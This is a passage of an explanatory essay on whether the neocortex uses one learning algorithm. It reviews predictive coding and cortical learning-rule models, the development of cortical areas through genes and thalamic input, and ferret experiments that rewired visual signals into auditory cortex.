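So far only activity has changed. The equations that Bastos and colleagues match to the cortex likewise describe perception, not how synapses change. But a learning rule follows from the same cost function. Changing g by ηΠεμ also reduces the error, and this requires only the activity of the error cell and of the cell that holds the guess. *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (Das, Ray and Bhattacharya, 2026) cites work by Millidge and colleagues showing that predictive coding networks can approximate the weight changes of backpropagation using only local computations, and under some conditions match them exactly.

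Bastos and colleagues found all but two of the connections their scheme needs in measurements from the visual cortex of cats and rats. Both exceptions involved inhibitory cells in layer IV. The scheme also predicts relatively more fast activity in the upper layers and more slow activity in the deep ones, because guesses build up gradually from errors and so smooth them out. The prediction matches the rhythms described in the previous section but does not explain their particular frequencies.

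Most of the physiological evidence concerns surprise. Cells in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, respond less to predictable sequences of pictures. Human auditory cortex responds more when a repeated sound changes. When researchers cooled a motion-sensitive area in monkeys, cells in lower visual areas responded less to small stimuli but more to large ones, as expected if the higher area had been predicting the large patterns. The studies that Bastos and colleagues tabulate all used sights or sounds, so they provide little evidence about planning or movement. A stronger response to a surprise also doesn't show how synapses learn from it.

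*Is predictive coding theory articulated enough to be testable?* (2015), a commentary on their model, found that a gap remained between the mathematics and concrete neural mechanisms, above all in how cells compute the error. Finding the right cells is also a large task, because models of this kind need separate classes of neuron for predictions, errors and precision (Shipp, 2024, *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry*).

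### Errors as changes over time

Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, thinks the cortex doesn't need separate error cells. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), he proposes that a cell's error is the difference between its activity at two moments. The cortex first settles into a prediction, then the outcome arrives, and the cycle takes about 200 milliseconds.

The proposed source of both signals is a loop through the thalamus. Cells in layer VI of many areas send numerous, fairly weak fibres to a part of the thalamus called the pulvinar, where they produce a prediction. A few very strong fibres from layer V of lower areas then drive the pulvinar to represent the outcome, in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds. The pulvinar sends both patterns back to the cortex in turn. Because cortical areas excite one another in both directions, a change at the output also changes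 activity in earlier layers, and the size of that change approximates the error that backpropagation would have delivered. Frontal cortex has a similar loop through another part of the thalamus, so the scheme could in principle apply far beyond vision.

An earlier rule of O'Reilly's, which Marblestone and colleagues describe, compares the product of activity on the two sides of a synapse early and late in the cycle. In simplified form,

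Δw = η(x₂h₂ − x₁h₁)

where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the prediction and the outcome. If both cells fire at 25 spikes a second and then at 50, the synapse should strengthen. In the opposite order it should weaken, and at any steady rate it should stay the same.

Jang and colleagues tested this pattern in 2026 by driving pairs of pyramidal neurons in a dish, with 100 milliseconds at each rate and ten repetitions. O'Reilly, who worked on the experiment, reports that all the predictions held. The steady 50-spike condition is the most informative because a simple Hebbian rule predicts the most strengthening there, but the synapses did not change. This is good evidence for the rule in that preparation. However, the experiment did not involve the thalamic loop, and O'Reilly does not identify the brain area the neurons came from. Supporting the claim that one rule operates across the cortex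 would require the same result from several areas.

O'Reilly also argues that backpropagation is the only learning method known to scale to human-level intelligence, and that the cortex must therefore approximate it. The success of artificial networks makes this plausible, but evolution may have found a method that engineers haven't.

### Upper layers that predict deeper ones

Rui Ponte Costa's group at Oxford proposes another division of jobs among the layers. In the model from *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* (Nejad, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2025), layers II and III predict the input that layer V is about to receive. The model relies on the direct path from the thalamus to layer V mentioned in the previous section. Signals that go through layer IV arrive slightly later, so at any moment the upper layers have older input than layer V. In the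 University of Oxford's example of a falling apple, the upper layers predict the fall, and the input to layer V shows whether it happened.

Let z₄, z₂₃ and z₅ be the activity of the layers, x the input from the thalamus and c the context from other areas. At time t,

z₂₃(t) = σ(A z₄(t−1) + B c(t))

z₅(t) = σ(αW z₂₃(t) + D x(t))

where A, B, W and D are sets of synaptic strengths, α reduces the effect of the upper layers on layer V, and σ keeps activity within limits. The main cost is the squared difference between prediction and outcome:

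½(W z₂₃(t) − z₅(t))²

On its own, this loss has a useless solution in which both layers give the same constant output whatever the animal sees. The model therefore has a second loss, which penalises layer V if its activity is not enough to reconstruct the input.

Apart from a correction for α, the rule for W changes each synapse in proportion to (z₅ − Wz₂₃)z₂₃. A synapse weakens when layer V is less active than predicted and strengthens when layer V is more active than predicted. Recordings from primary sensory cortex show a similar switch from weakening to strengthening as layer V cells become more excited. In the trained model, as in real sensory cortex, activity is sparsest in layers II and III.

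The most detailed test of Nejad and colleagues' model uses recordings from the visual cortex of running mice. The scenery normally moved at a speed that matched the animal's running. When the scenery suddenly stopped, most cells in layers II and III became more excited, while nearly all the excitatory cells in layer V became less so. Nejad and colleagues found errors with the same signs in their model. However, they compared the recordings with the slope of the loss with respect to each cell's activity, because the model has no neurons that fire to signal an error. It is still unknown how real neurons would carry these errors.

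The model also needs feedback from layer V to the upper layers, though sparse, random connections were enough for its simple task of predicting how a striped patch would rotate. Nejad and colleagues did not simulate a chain of areas, so their model is a candidate for how one area learns, but they have not shown that it solves credit assignment across many. Their comparisons with real tissue come from sensory cortex. Extending the model to motor cortex would depend on whether the thin layer IV found there in mice supplies the necessary delay.

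These three theories give the same cells incompatible roles. In the first, the upper layers send errors. In the second, they carry predictions and outcomes at different times, and in the third, they make predictions. Stimulation could help decide between the theories. In the Oxford model, stronger activity in layer V during a mismatch first shrinks the errors in the upper layers and then reverses them.

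### The same algorithms for sight, sound and touch

The most direct test of one algorithm on several senses dates from 2011. In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, Saxe, Bhand and colleagues trained five standard algorithms on pictures, sounds and patterns of touch. All five learn without labels and describe each input with a small number of active units. The researchers then compared these units with neurons in the primary visual, auditory and touch cortex of cats and monkeys.

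No ready-made collection of natural touch data existed, so volunteers in latex gloves grasped objects dusted with white powder. Photographs of 1,248 grasps showed where the powder had rubbed off on the glove. The units trained on these images mostly responded to one finger, and those that responded to the palm covered larger patches of skin, as in the monkey's touch cortex. Units trained on pictures responded to edges at particular angles. Units trained on sound covered a similar range of frequencies to auditory neurons.

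None of the algorithms produced the blob-shaped visual responses that some V1 cells have, and their auditory units responded to slow changes in sound that real neurons filter out. The team also trained about 60,000 models and chose the best settings for each sense separately. When they applied settings chosen on one sense to the others, the models fit the neural data slightly less well but matched and missed the same features.

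All five algorithms also reproduced three effects of unusual experience when the researchers altered the training data to match. Kittens that wear goggles that let through only one orientation develop unusually many cells that respond to that orientation, and rats raised with a pulsing tone develop unusually many that respond to its frequency. In monkeys with two fingers surgically joined, some touch cells come to respond to both fingers.

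This is good evidence that one algorithm could produce the early responses of three senses. But all five algorithms did about equally well, so the result doesn't show which one the brain uses. Saxe and colleagues note that different biological mechanisms could give the same outcome, provided they all favour sparse activity. The comparison also covers only simple, roughly linear responses at the first cortical stage of each sense, and doesn't include the areas where credit assignment is hardest.

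### Computations that may need their own machinery

Marcus and colleagues doubt that the cortex has a single circuit. They list basic computations that the brain may carry out in different ways, including working memory, decision-making, routing information, putting events in order and variable binding, which means temporarily tying a role to whatever fills it. Someone who hears "the dog chased the cat" binds "dog" to the chaser, and can do the same with an animal they have never heard of. Computers bind variables using memory registers, but it isn't obvious how a sheet of neurons that learns statistical patterns would do it. Marcus and colleagues compare the cortex to a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose standard blocks an engineer can configure to do different things.

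Artificial networks have since acquired many of these abilities through training, and in a transformer, backpropagation adjusts all the weights. Marblestone and colleagues also cite simple networks that learned to calculate with probabilities without having that ability built in. So a different computation does not require a different learning rule, though it may still require helpful architecture. For example, every block of a transformer contains an attention mechanism, which engineers designed to route information from one part of the input to another.

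Some of the special machinery could also lie outside the neocortex. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that the thalamus routes information, the hippocampus helps with navigation, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, control when discrete decisions take effect. A cortex with one learning rule could draw on all of them, so Marcus and colleagues' list is a stronger argument against a uniform brain than against a uniform cortex.

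### Several rules in one neuron

Measurements of real synapses challenge the idea of a single rule more directly. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the change in a synapse depends on whether the sending or the receiving cell fires first, within a few thousandths of a second. Marblestone and colleagues describe this as a collection of different rules. The firing order has the reverse effect at some synapses and no effect at others, and the time window varies.

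The learning rule can even differ between branches of the same cell. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) followed individual synapses on pyramidal cells in layers II and III of the motor cortex while mice learned a movement. Synapses on the branches that reach towards the surface of the cortex tended to strengthen if they were active together with their neighbours, while those on the branches around the cell body strengthened if their activity coincided with the cell's own firing. Blocking that firing reduced strengthening only on the branches around the cell body.

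Layer V cells also seem to have a faster kind of plasticity. O'Reilly describes how a long-lasting voltage change in their distant branches can alter synapses that were active several seconds earlier. O'Reilly thinks this quickly adjusts the cortex's output, in addition to slower learning elsewhere.

These findings rule out the simplest version of a shared learning rule, in which every cortical synapse changes in the same way, but every area could still use the same set of rules at corresponding places on its cells. Repeating the motor cortex experiment in other areas, such as visual and prefrontal cortex, would test this. If the two kinds of branch swapped rules there, or one rule was missing, that would be strong evidence against cortical uniformity.

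### One way of learning, many things to learn

Marblestone and colleagues proposed in 2016 that cortical areas learn in the same way but have different cost functions. This view falls between strict uniformity and a collection of unrelated algorithms. Under strict uniformity, every area would also have the same cost function, such as the error in predicting its input, and areas would differ only because their inputs differ.

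One of their examples is an area that learns to recognise faces. At first, a crude innate signal might train it to detect two dots above a line. Later, signals from areas that deal with social reward could train it to tell expressions apart. The synapses might follow the same learning rule throughout, but nothing in particular would lead a purely predictive learner with the same visual input to concentrate on faces.

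Marblestone and colleagues also give an evolutionary reason for the split. An improvement to a shared learning method would help the whole cortex at once, and a change to one area's cost function could improve that area without disturbing the rest. The argument is sensible, but it shows only why such a design would be useful. Much of their more direct evidence comes from other animals and from brain structures outside the cortex. In flies, for instance, twenty types of dopamine neuron connect to separate compartments of a structure called the mushroom body, where they train different responses to smell.

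This view and strict uniformity both predict that two areas can respond differently. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to give two areas the same pattern of input and measure how their synapses change. If one cost function predicted the changes in both, allowing for differences in speed, that would favour strict uniformity. If the changes fit different cost functions, researchers could look for the signal responsible, then block it or send it to the other area. Marblestone and colleagues suggest working backwards from observed synaptic changes to the cost function that would explain them, though in 2016 they considered it too difficult to track enough synapses at once.

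Some results would still be open to argument. The Oxford model adds a prediction loss to a reconstruction loss. If two areas weighted these losses differently, a defender of uniformity could reasonably say that both use the same rule with different settings. That would be harder to argue if a reward signal worked in only one area.

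## How does a patch of cortex become a visual, auditory or motor area?

Cortical areas are arranged in much the same way in every healthy member of a species. In humans, for example, the primary visual cortex is at the back of the brain, and the primary touch cortex is much further forward, next to the motor cortex. A shared learning rule would not by itself explain this consistency. Since the late 1980s, developmental biologists have debated whether the cells that generate the cortex already carry a map of its areas, or whether fibres from the thalamus give each area its identity later. Experiments now support a mixture of the two, in which genes lay out broad regions before the fibres arrive and the fibres then produce many of the finer differences between neighbouring areas.

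### Protomap and protocortex

The neuroscientist Pasko Rakic proposed the protomap hypothesis in 1988. Cortical pyramidal cells come from progenitor cells that divide in a layer deep inside the embryo's brain. According to Rakic, these progenitors already vary from place to place in ways that determine which area their offspring will form. The new neurons migrate straight outwards, which preserves this map in the developing cortex.

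Dennis O'Leary proposed the rival protocortex hypothesis a year later. On his view, the early cortex is essentially the same everywhere, and cues from incoming thalamic fibres divide it into areas. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori (2003), in *Generating the Cerebral Cortical Area Map*, describe the evidence that made this view attractive. The layers of different areas look alike until late in development, and early transplant experiments suggested that a patch of cortex could change its identity. Labelling studies also showed newborn neurons spreading sideways, which would scramble any map laid down among the progenitors. This movement later turned out to be compatible with a protomap, because in rodents most or all of these cells are inhibitory neurons born outside the cortex, while pyramidal cells migrate outwards.

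The protomap hypothesis predicts that progenitors differ from place to place before thalamic fibres arrive, that areas begin to form even without those fibres, and that a transplanted patch of cortex keeps the identity of its original site. The protocortex hypothesis predicts that progenitors are uniform, that no areas form without thalamic fibres, and that a transplanted patch takes on the identity of its new site.

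### From a protein gradient to an area

The process begins with signalling centres, small groups of cells at the edges of the future cortex that release proteins into the tissue around them. A centre at the front releases FGF8 and several related growth factors. Another, along the inner edge of each hemisphere, releases proteins from the WNT and BMP families. In the simplest model, each protein is most concentrated near its source, and progenitor cells respond differently to different concentrations.

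A small calculation shows how this could place an area. Suppose that the future cortex is eight units long and that the concentration of FGF8 halves with every unit of distance from the front:

c(x) = S × 2⁻ˣ

where S is the strength of the source and x is the distance from it. Suppose also that touch cortex forms wherever the concentration is between 2 and 4. If S is 8, touch cortex forms between one and two units from the front. Doubling S moves it back by one unit, and halving S moves it forward by one. A second source of strength 8 at the back would produce a second touch area, about one to two units from the back, with its front-to-back order reversed. The calculation also shows that a smooth gradient can produce a sharp border, provided that cells switch from one fate to another at a particular concentration.

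Real development involves several overlapping signals, and biologists are less sure that FGF8 spreads and acts in this simple way. The signals act partly by changing transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. One of them, Emx2, favours areas towards the back and inner edge of the cortex, while another, Pax6, favours those towards the front and outer edge. According to the review *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits* (Guillamón-Vivancos, Aníbal-Martínez and colleagues, 2025), mice without Emx2 have larger front and outer areas and smaller back and inner ones, and mice without Pax6 show the opposite pattern. In *Genetic mechanisms control the linear scaling*, Zembrzycki, Stocker and colleagues (2015) used mice with more or less Emx2 than usual to change the size of V1 in both directions, and the higher visual areas changed size in proportion.

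Thalamic fibres arrive while cortical neurons are still maturing. In rodents they reach the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the cortex, about 15 days after conception. They stay there for a few days, forming synapses with subplate cells, and grow into layer IV shortly before birth. Proteins on the surface of cortical cells help guide the fibres. One of these proteins, ephrin-A5, varies in concentration across the cortex, and different thalamic fibres carry different amounts of its receptors.

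Activity then refines the connections, at first without input from the senses. From about day 14, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the mouse thalamus. Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues report that more frequent waves in the part of the thalamus that serves one sense enlarge the primary cortical area for that sense. The waves also help to arrange the touch cortex as a map of the body. Spontaneous bursts from the retina and other sense organs refine the maps further, as does ordinary experience later.

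### Moving the source of FGF8

In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove tested the role of FGF8 by changing where mouse embryos produced it. They used electrical pulses to insert genes into the future cortex on embryonic day 11.5, shortly after it begins to make neurons. The pups were born normally, so the researchers could examine the finished areas, and they could easily locate the touch cortex by its whisker barrels.

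Extra FGF8 at the front enlarged the front areas, shrank those behind them and moved the barrels into the back half of the hemisphere. A molecule that soaks up FGF8 did the opposite, moving the barrels into the front half. When the researchers added a new source of FGF8 at the back, some mice grew a second set of barrels. These sometimes merged with the normal ones, but in several mice they formed a separate field that seemed to be a mirror image of the original, as the calculation above would predict.

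The extra barrels had the usual arrangement of cells and appeared to receive working fibres from the touch part of the thalamus. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori also mention preliminary evidence that destroying a whisker's root removed barrels from both sets. So a change made days before thalamic fibres reached the cortex moved or copied a whole area, including its gene activity, cell layout and inputs. The protomap hypothesis explains this much better than the idea that the cortex starts as a sheet of identical cells.

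Experiments on other mice show that the thalamus and cortex first develop their patterns separately. In one strain with about 80 per cent less FGF8 than usual, patterns of gene activity in the cortex shifted forwards, but the thalamic fibres were arranged almost normally at birth. Mutations in the genes Ebf1 and Dlx1/2 shifted the fibres but left the cortical gene patterns in place. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori suggest that cues along the route guide the fibres at first and that cues in the cortex take over later. This would explain why thalamic fibres had found the displaced barrels in the 2001 experiment, in which the researchers examined the mice after birth.

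### Cortex without thalamic fibres

A more direct way to distinguish the two hypotheses is to study a cortex that thalamic fibres never reach. *Early neocortical regionalization in the absence of thalamic innervation* (Miyashita-Lin, Hevner and colleagues, 1999) examined mice that lack Gbx2, a gene thalamic neurons need to develop normally. Their cortex still formed regions of gene activity that foreshadow the borders of areas. *Graded and areal expression patterns of regulatory genes and cadherins* (Nakagawa, Johnson and O'Leary, 1999) reported normal-looking patterns in a second strain without thalamic input to the cortex. O'Leary had proposed the protocortex hypothesis, and this study is some of the best evidence against its original form.

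Researchers also removed pieces of cortex from young embryos and kept them alive in a dish, where the pieces switched on some regional genes in the right places. *Molecular regionalization of the neocortex* reasonably concludes that the early cortex contains information about position, and that several later steps in its regional development can happen without the thalamus.

However, mice without Gbx2 die at birth, so they can show only how areas begin to form. A region with the right early gene activity might still fail to become a working visual or touch area. The thalamus may also influence progenitors, which makes the hypotheses harder to separate. In primates, the progenitors of V1 divide faster than those of neighbouring areas, which helps to explain why V1 has so many neurons under each patch of surface. According to Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori, this faster division may be partly due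 to a growth signal from early thalamic fibres. If so, the progenitors would carry a map, as Rakic proposed, but the thalamus would have helped to form it.

### Giving cortical cells a different input

Transplants provide the best evidence for flexibility. In 1991 Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary took pieces of visual cortex from rat embryos and placed them in the touch cortex of newborn rats. Touch fibres from the thalamus grew into the transplants, and the tissue developed barrels, which visual cortex does not normally have. Young visual cortex can therefore form one of the most distinctive structures of another area. The experiment compared anatomy and did not test whether the transplants could process touch as well as the tissue they replaced.

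Later experiments left the cortex in place and removed its usual input. For *Geniculocortical input drives genetic distinctions between primary and higher-order visual areas* (2013), Chou, Babot and colleagues studied mice without the fibres that normally run from the visual thalamus to V1. A broad visual region still formed, but the differences in gene activity that usually distinguish V1 from the higher visual areas did not develop. O'Leary, who also worked on this study, concluded that "genes only create a rough lay-out of cortical areas" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2013). He argued that thalamic input must complete the division to allow fine sensory processing.

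In *Modality-specific thalamocortical inputs instruct the identity of postsynaptic L4 neurons* (2014), Pouchelon, Gambino and colleagues tested whether the source of a cortical area's input matters as well as its presence. One part of the mouse thalamus carries touch signals and sends fibres to layer IV of the primary touch cortex (S1). Another part carries signals related to pain, and its fibres reach layer IV only in the secondary touch cortex (S2). The team studied mice whose touch neurons in the thalamus died within four days of birth. Fibres from the pain-related part grew into layer IV of S1 in place of the touch fibres and formed working synapses there.

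The researchers had identified 74 genes typical of layer IV in S1 and another 74 typical of layer IV in S2. In the rewired cells, 62 of the S1 genes became less active and 50 of the S2 genes became more active. The researchers compared these mice with others that had no thalamic input and found that some genes changed their activity because the touch fibres were lost, and others because the pain-related ones were gained. The rewired cells also responded both to whisker movement and to an injection of capsaicin, the irritant in chilli peppers, whereas normal layer IV cells in S1 do not respond to capsaicin. The mice did worse than normal ones on tasks that require fine touch and reacted more strongly to pain.

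But the cells were only partly respecified. They ended up between the S1 and S2 types and kept the general identity of layer IV neurons. When the researchers destroyed the touch part of the thalamus ten days after birth, the other fibres did not take its place. So the input to a cortical neuron can change what kind of neuron it becomes, but only within limits and during a short period.

The thalamus also affects the development of non-sensory areas of cortex. *The Thalamus Regulates Retinoic Acid Signaling and Development of Parvalbumin Interneurons* reports that deleting the gene Gbx2 from the thalamus of mice left few connections between the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex. The gene Cyp26b1, which normally switches on in part of the prefrontal cortex soon after birth, stayed off. This result concerns only one gene, and nobody has yet rewired a frontal area as thoroughly as Pouchelon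 and colleagues rewired S1.

### A sharp border in the human fetus

Most of these experiments used rodents, and biologists cannot repeat them on human embryos, but they can look for early differences between human cortical areas. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* (Qian, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) presents an atlas of more than 18 million cells from eight cortical areas at seven points in development. The team used MERFISH, which makes the RNA copies of chosen genes visible in thin slices of tissue, to see which of those genes were active in each cell and where the cell lay. They measured 300 genes in most samples and 960 in some later ones.

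The six layers were already distinct in gene activity at 22 weeks of gestation, about three months before they look different under a microscope. Areas also differed by then, with gradual change from one to the next across most of the cortex. Of the 24 subtypes of excitatory neuron that connect cortical areas to one another, 15 became steadily more common towards either the front or the back, as did 7 of the 25 subtypes that send their output beyond the cortex. The layers and the broad types of neuron were largely the same throughout.

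The border between V1 and V2 was an exception. At 20 weeks the two areas looked identical under the microscope, but four neuron subtypes in V1 gave way to four counterparts in V2 at a clear line. The V1 subtypes occurred nowhere else, while the V2 subtypes also occurred in many other parts of the cortex. Expression of most of the genes involved changed over one or two millimetres, but expression of NPY changed abruptly. NPY marked the same border in fetal macaques, but the researchers found no similar pattern in developing mice or ferrets.

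The border between V1 and V2 forms later than expected for a feature of a protomap. At 18 weeks, the two areas differed only modestly in their mixture of neurons, and neither had a subtype of its own. Even at 20 weeks, the researchers found the border only in neurons that had reached the cortex, not among progenitors or migrating neurons. Qian and colleagues therefore propose that progenitors set up the gradual differences between areas, and that a second process makes V1 distinct after its neurons arrive.

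Thalamic fibres are an obvious candidate for that second process, and the timing does not rule them out. They reach the human cortex by weeks 12 to 14, at least six weeks before the border appears. In *Development of the early fetal human thalamus*, Alhesain, Alzu'bi and colleagues (2025) could recognise separate thalamic nuclei, the clusters of cells that serve different cortical areas, 14 weeks after conception. This is about week 16 on Qian and colleagues' scale, which starts roughly two weeks before conception. So by the time the border appears, the thalamus has both the fibres and the internal divisions it would need to affect V1 and V2 differently.

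V1 had a higher density of synapses than V2 at 20 weeks but not at 18 weeks. The genes most active in V1's layer IV cells included many for building synapses, as one would expect if thalamic fibres were connecting there.

Animal experiments make the thalamic explanation more plausible. Damage to the visual fibres of fetal macaques disrupts the normal layering of V1. Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied mice from three to about five weeks after birth, when vision strongly affects the cortex, and found that some types of neuron in layers II and III of V1 need visual input to develop properly. Qian and colleagues cite this and other rodent studies as evidence that V1 neurons deprived of input drift towards a "default" identity like that of V2. They also found that two of the genes involved had similar patterns of activity in the V1 of human fetuses at 20 weeks and in four-week-old mice. But human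 fetuses have not yet opened their eyes at 20 weeks, so any thalamic signal that shapes the border must come from something other than sight.

All this evidence is indirect. Thalamic input might only sharpen a difference that cortical genes had already begun, and the modest difference at 18 weeks fits this. Cortical neurons might also produce a sharp border on their own by switching fate along a gradient. V1 may not be the only exception, because Qian and colleagues could not locate the primary touch and auditory areas precisely enough to look for similar borders around them.

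### Similar activity in five ferret areas

In *Common modular architecture across diverse cortical areas in early development*, Powell, Hein and colleagues (2024) compared young cortical areas by how their neurons fire, rather than by gene activity, before most senses are fully working. They injected the cortex of young ferrets with a virus that makes active neurons glow, and filmed it 21 to 24 days after birth, one to two weeks before the ferrets' eyes and ear canals would open. They recorded from the primary visual, auditory and touch areas, the prefrontal cortex, and the posterior parietal cortex, which combines information from several senses.

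In all five areas, spontaneous activity appeared in patches a few tenths of a millimetre wide. Different combinations of patches were active at different moments, and some patches more than two millimetres apart tended to be active together. Closer imaging of layers II and III showed that neighbouring neurons within a patch were active at the same time, with few silent cells between them.

The researchers measured how regular the patches were in size and spacing, which they called modularity, and the typical distance from one patch to the next, or wavelength. They also measured how much the patches stood out from the cortex around them and how closely the activity of nearby neurons matched. Powell and colleagues report these averages:

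| Area | Modularity | Wavelength (mm) | Patch strength | Correlation between nearby neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal | 0.10 | 0.92 | 2.72 | 0.67 |
| Posterior parietal | 0.10 | 0.87 | 2.92 | 0.77 |
| Primary auditory | 0.10 | 0.84 | 3.09 | 0.67 |
| Primary touch (S1) | 0.10 | 0.83 | 2.38 | 0.49 |
| Primary visual (V1) | 0.11 | 0.86 | 3.74 | 0.73 |

Neither modularity nor wavelength differed significantly between areas. However, patches were weakest in the touch area (S1) and strongest in the visual area (V1). Nearby neurons were less closely matched in S1 than in any other area, and activity followed a smaller range of patterns in S1 than in V1. The researchers suggest that S1 may be further along in development because touch signals reach the cortex before visual or auditory signals do.

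The study used only four to six animals for each area, so it could have missed modest differences, but the average wavelengths were within about a tenth of each other. The ferrets were under light anaesthesia. Earlier work in V1 had found that light anaesthesia changes how often spontaneous events occur but not their spatial pattern, though nobody had checked the effect in the other four areas.

Any explanation for such similar patterns has to work outside vision. Some theories attribute the patches in V1 to the arrangement of cells in the retina or to spontaneous activity there, but neither could easily organise the prefrontal cortex. Powell and colleagues think it simpler to suppose that each area generates patches through its own local connections. They call the result a "pluripotent cortical substrate", meaning tissue that could develop in several ways depending on its input. Surgeons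 have rewired ferrets so that visual signals reach the auditory cortex. If Powell and colleagues are right, that cortex was already organised in patches before the signals arrived.

### How areas can be both different and alike

The human and ferret results are compatible because they describe different properties. Qian and colleagues measured which genes were active in each cell, and Powell and colleagues measured how neural activity was arranged across the cortical surface. In many models of self-organising tissue, the spacing of patches depends mainly on how far excitation and inhibition spread. Two areas with the same spread could therefore have the same patch spacing even if their cells differed in dozens of genes. The ferret study also did not compare V1 with V2, and ferrets seem to lack the early gene border that Qian and colleagues found between those areas in humans and macaques.

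The ferret result is weaker support for the original protocortex hypothesis than it may appear, because three weeks after birth, thalamic fibres have already reached the cortex and genes have already given its regions different identities. The similarity shows that areas with different genetic identities can still share a layout of activity, which fits cortical uniformity well. But a shared layout does not establish that the areas' synapses follow the same learning rule, because the same pattern of activity could drive different kinds of synaptic change.

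The evidence for early interchangeability is weaker, at least in its strictest form. The FGF8 experiments and the mice without thalamic input show that patches of young cortex differ before they receive sensory signals. The transplants and the rewired touch cortex show that, for a while, a patch can still take on much of another area's character despite these differences. The mixture of S1 and S2 genes expressed in Pouchelon and colleagues' cells is a good indication of how far this flexibility goes.

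Genes can lay out the areas of the cortex without encoding knowledge of what those areas will process. Several of the molecules that distinguish early cortical regions, such as the ephrins and cadherins, help fibres grow and find their targets. They influence which signals a region will receive, but do not specify what those signals mean. In the duplicated barrels, for example, a new source of FGF8 was enough to produce a second whisker map, even though the protein carries no information about how many whiskers a mouse has or how they are arranged. FGF8 changed the identity and orientation of the tissue, and fibres carrying signals from the whiskers supplied the information about number and arrangement.

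In Elman and colleagues' terms, the map is innate architecture. It can still strongly influence learning by giving an area more neurons, a different mix of cell types or particular inputs. Timing also matters, because if V1 begins to form synapses before V2, it can also begin to learn earlier. The experiments on area formation measured genes, fibres, cell shapes and firing patterns, but none tested for innate representations in synaptic strengths.

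## What does cortex do when it receives the wrong input, or none?

A young patch of cortex can take on some of the anatomy and gene activity of another area, but it might still be unable to do that area's work. In the best-known test, the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex. The ferrets could see with their auditory cortex, though less sharply than normal. Blindness and deafness deprive part of the cortex of its usual input without replacing it. In people born blind, areas that usually serve vision respond to touch, sound and grammar, but researchers disagree about whether these areas have learned to do anything new.

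### Visual signals in the auditory cortex

Ferrets are born with very immature brains. Surgeons operated one day after birth, when fibres from the thalamus had reached the area beneath the cortex but had not yet grown into it. They cut the auditory part of the thalamus off from its usual signals and removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many fibres from the retina normally end. Some retinal fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus instead. Its connections to the primary auditory cortex (A1) stayed in place, so A1 received visual signals by the route that usually carries auditory ones.

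*Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992) compared single cells in the A1 of the rewired ferrets with cells in normal V1. The A1 cells responded more weakly and to larger parts of the visual field, and they reacted more slowly when the researchers stimulated their inputs. But they preferred edges at particular angles and movement in particular directions about as strongly as V1 cells do.

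In V1, the orientation columns form a map in which different angles meet like slices of a cake at points called pinwheels. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur looked for a similar map in rewired A1. They showed moving stripes to ferrets and filmed the slight changes in light reflected from the cortex that accompany neural activity. The four rewired ferrets they imaged had orientation maps in A1, while two normal ferrets showed no visual activity there. The 42 cells they recorded in rewired A1 were as sharply tuned to orientation as the 48 they recorded in normal V1.

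The team also injected a tracer that marks the cells sending long sideways connections to the injected spot. These connections and the maps compare as follows:

| Measure | Normal A1 | Rewired A1 | Normal V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | No visual map | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Regularity of the connections | Low | Intermediate | High |

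In normal A1, sideways connections mostly run along strips of cells tuned to the same pitch. In rewired A1, they spread mainly at right angles to those strips and tended to join patches that preferred the same edge angle, as they do in V1. The surgeons had not touched the cortex or its fibres from the thalamus, so this is strong evidence that the pattern of input shapes wiring inside an area.

Still, the rewired A1 differed from V1. Sur told MIT News that it had "less graceful organization". Some of the difference may come from the input. Most of the retinal fibres that reached the auditory thalamus seem to belong to W cells, whereas V1 gets its signals from X and Y cells. The thalamus may have changed too. Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues describe experiments in which sensory parts of the thalamus lost their input from the sense organs and took on gene activity typical of parts that serve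 higher cortical areas. The ferret maps therefore reflect a whole altered pathway, and it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the cortex.

### What the ferrets perceived

Pressing gently on a closed eyelid makes a person see flashes of light. The traditional explanation is that activity in the visual pathway produces sight, whatever the cause. By the same reasoning, a ferret whose auditory cortex receives visual signals should hear sounds when light reaches its eyes.

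Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested this in 2000 with ferrets that had one rewired hemisphere. They trained the animals to respond one way to light and another way to sound. They then presented lights in a part of the visual field served only by the rewired pathway. The ferrets gave the response they had learned for light.

Lesions confirmed that the ferrets responded to light through the rewired auditory cortex. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reproduces the results for one ferret. Destroying the normal visual thalamus on the rewired side made little difference to its performance. When the original researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferret failed to detect most of the lights but still responded to sounds, presumably because its other hemisphere could still process sound.

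The rewired pathway could also distinguish fine stripes from coarser ones, but with lower acuity than the normal visual pathway. Pallas's laboratory later found that rewiring impaired the auditory cortex's remaining hearing function, according to Georgia State University.

### Three criteria for reorganisation

Tamar Makin and John Krakauer, neuroscientists at Cambridge and Johns Hopkins, argue that the cortex never truly reorganises, even early in life. They do not deny that experience changes the brain. They reserve the word "reorganisation" for cases that meet three criteria:

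- An area receives an input that it would not normally have or, in motor cortex, sends a new output.
- It performs a computation that the same area does not perform in a typical brain.
- These changes matter to behaviour.

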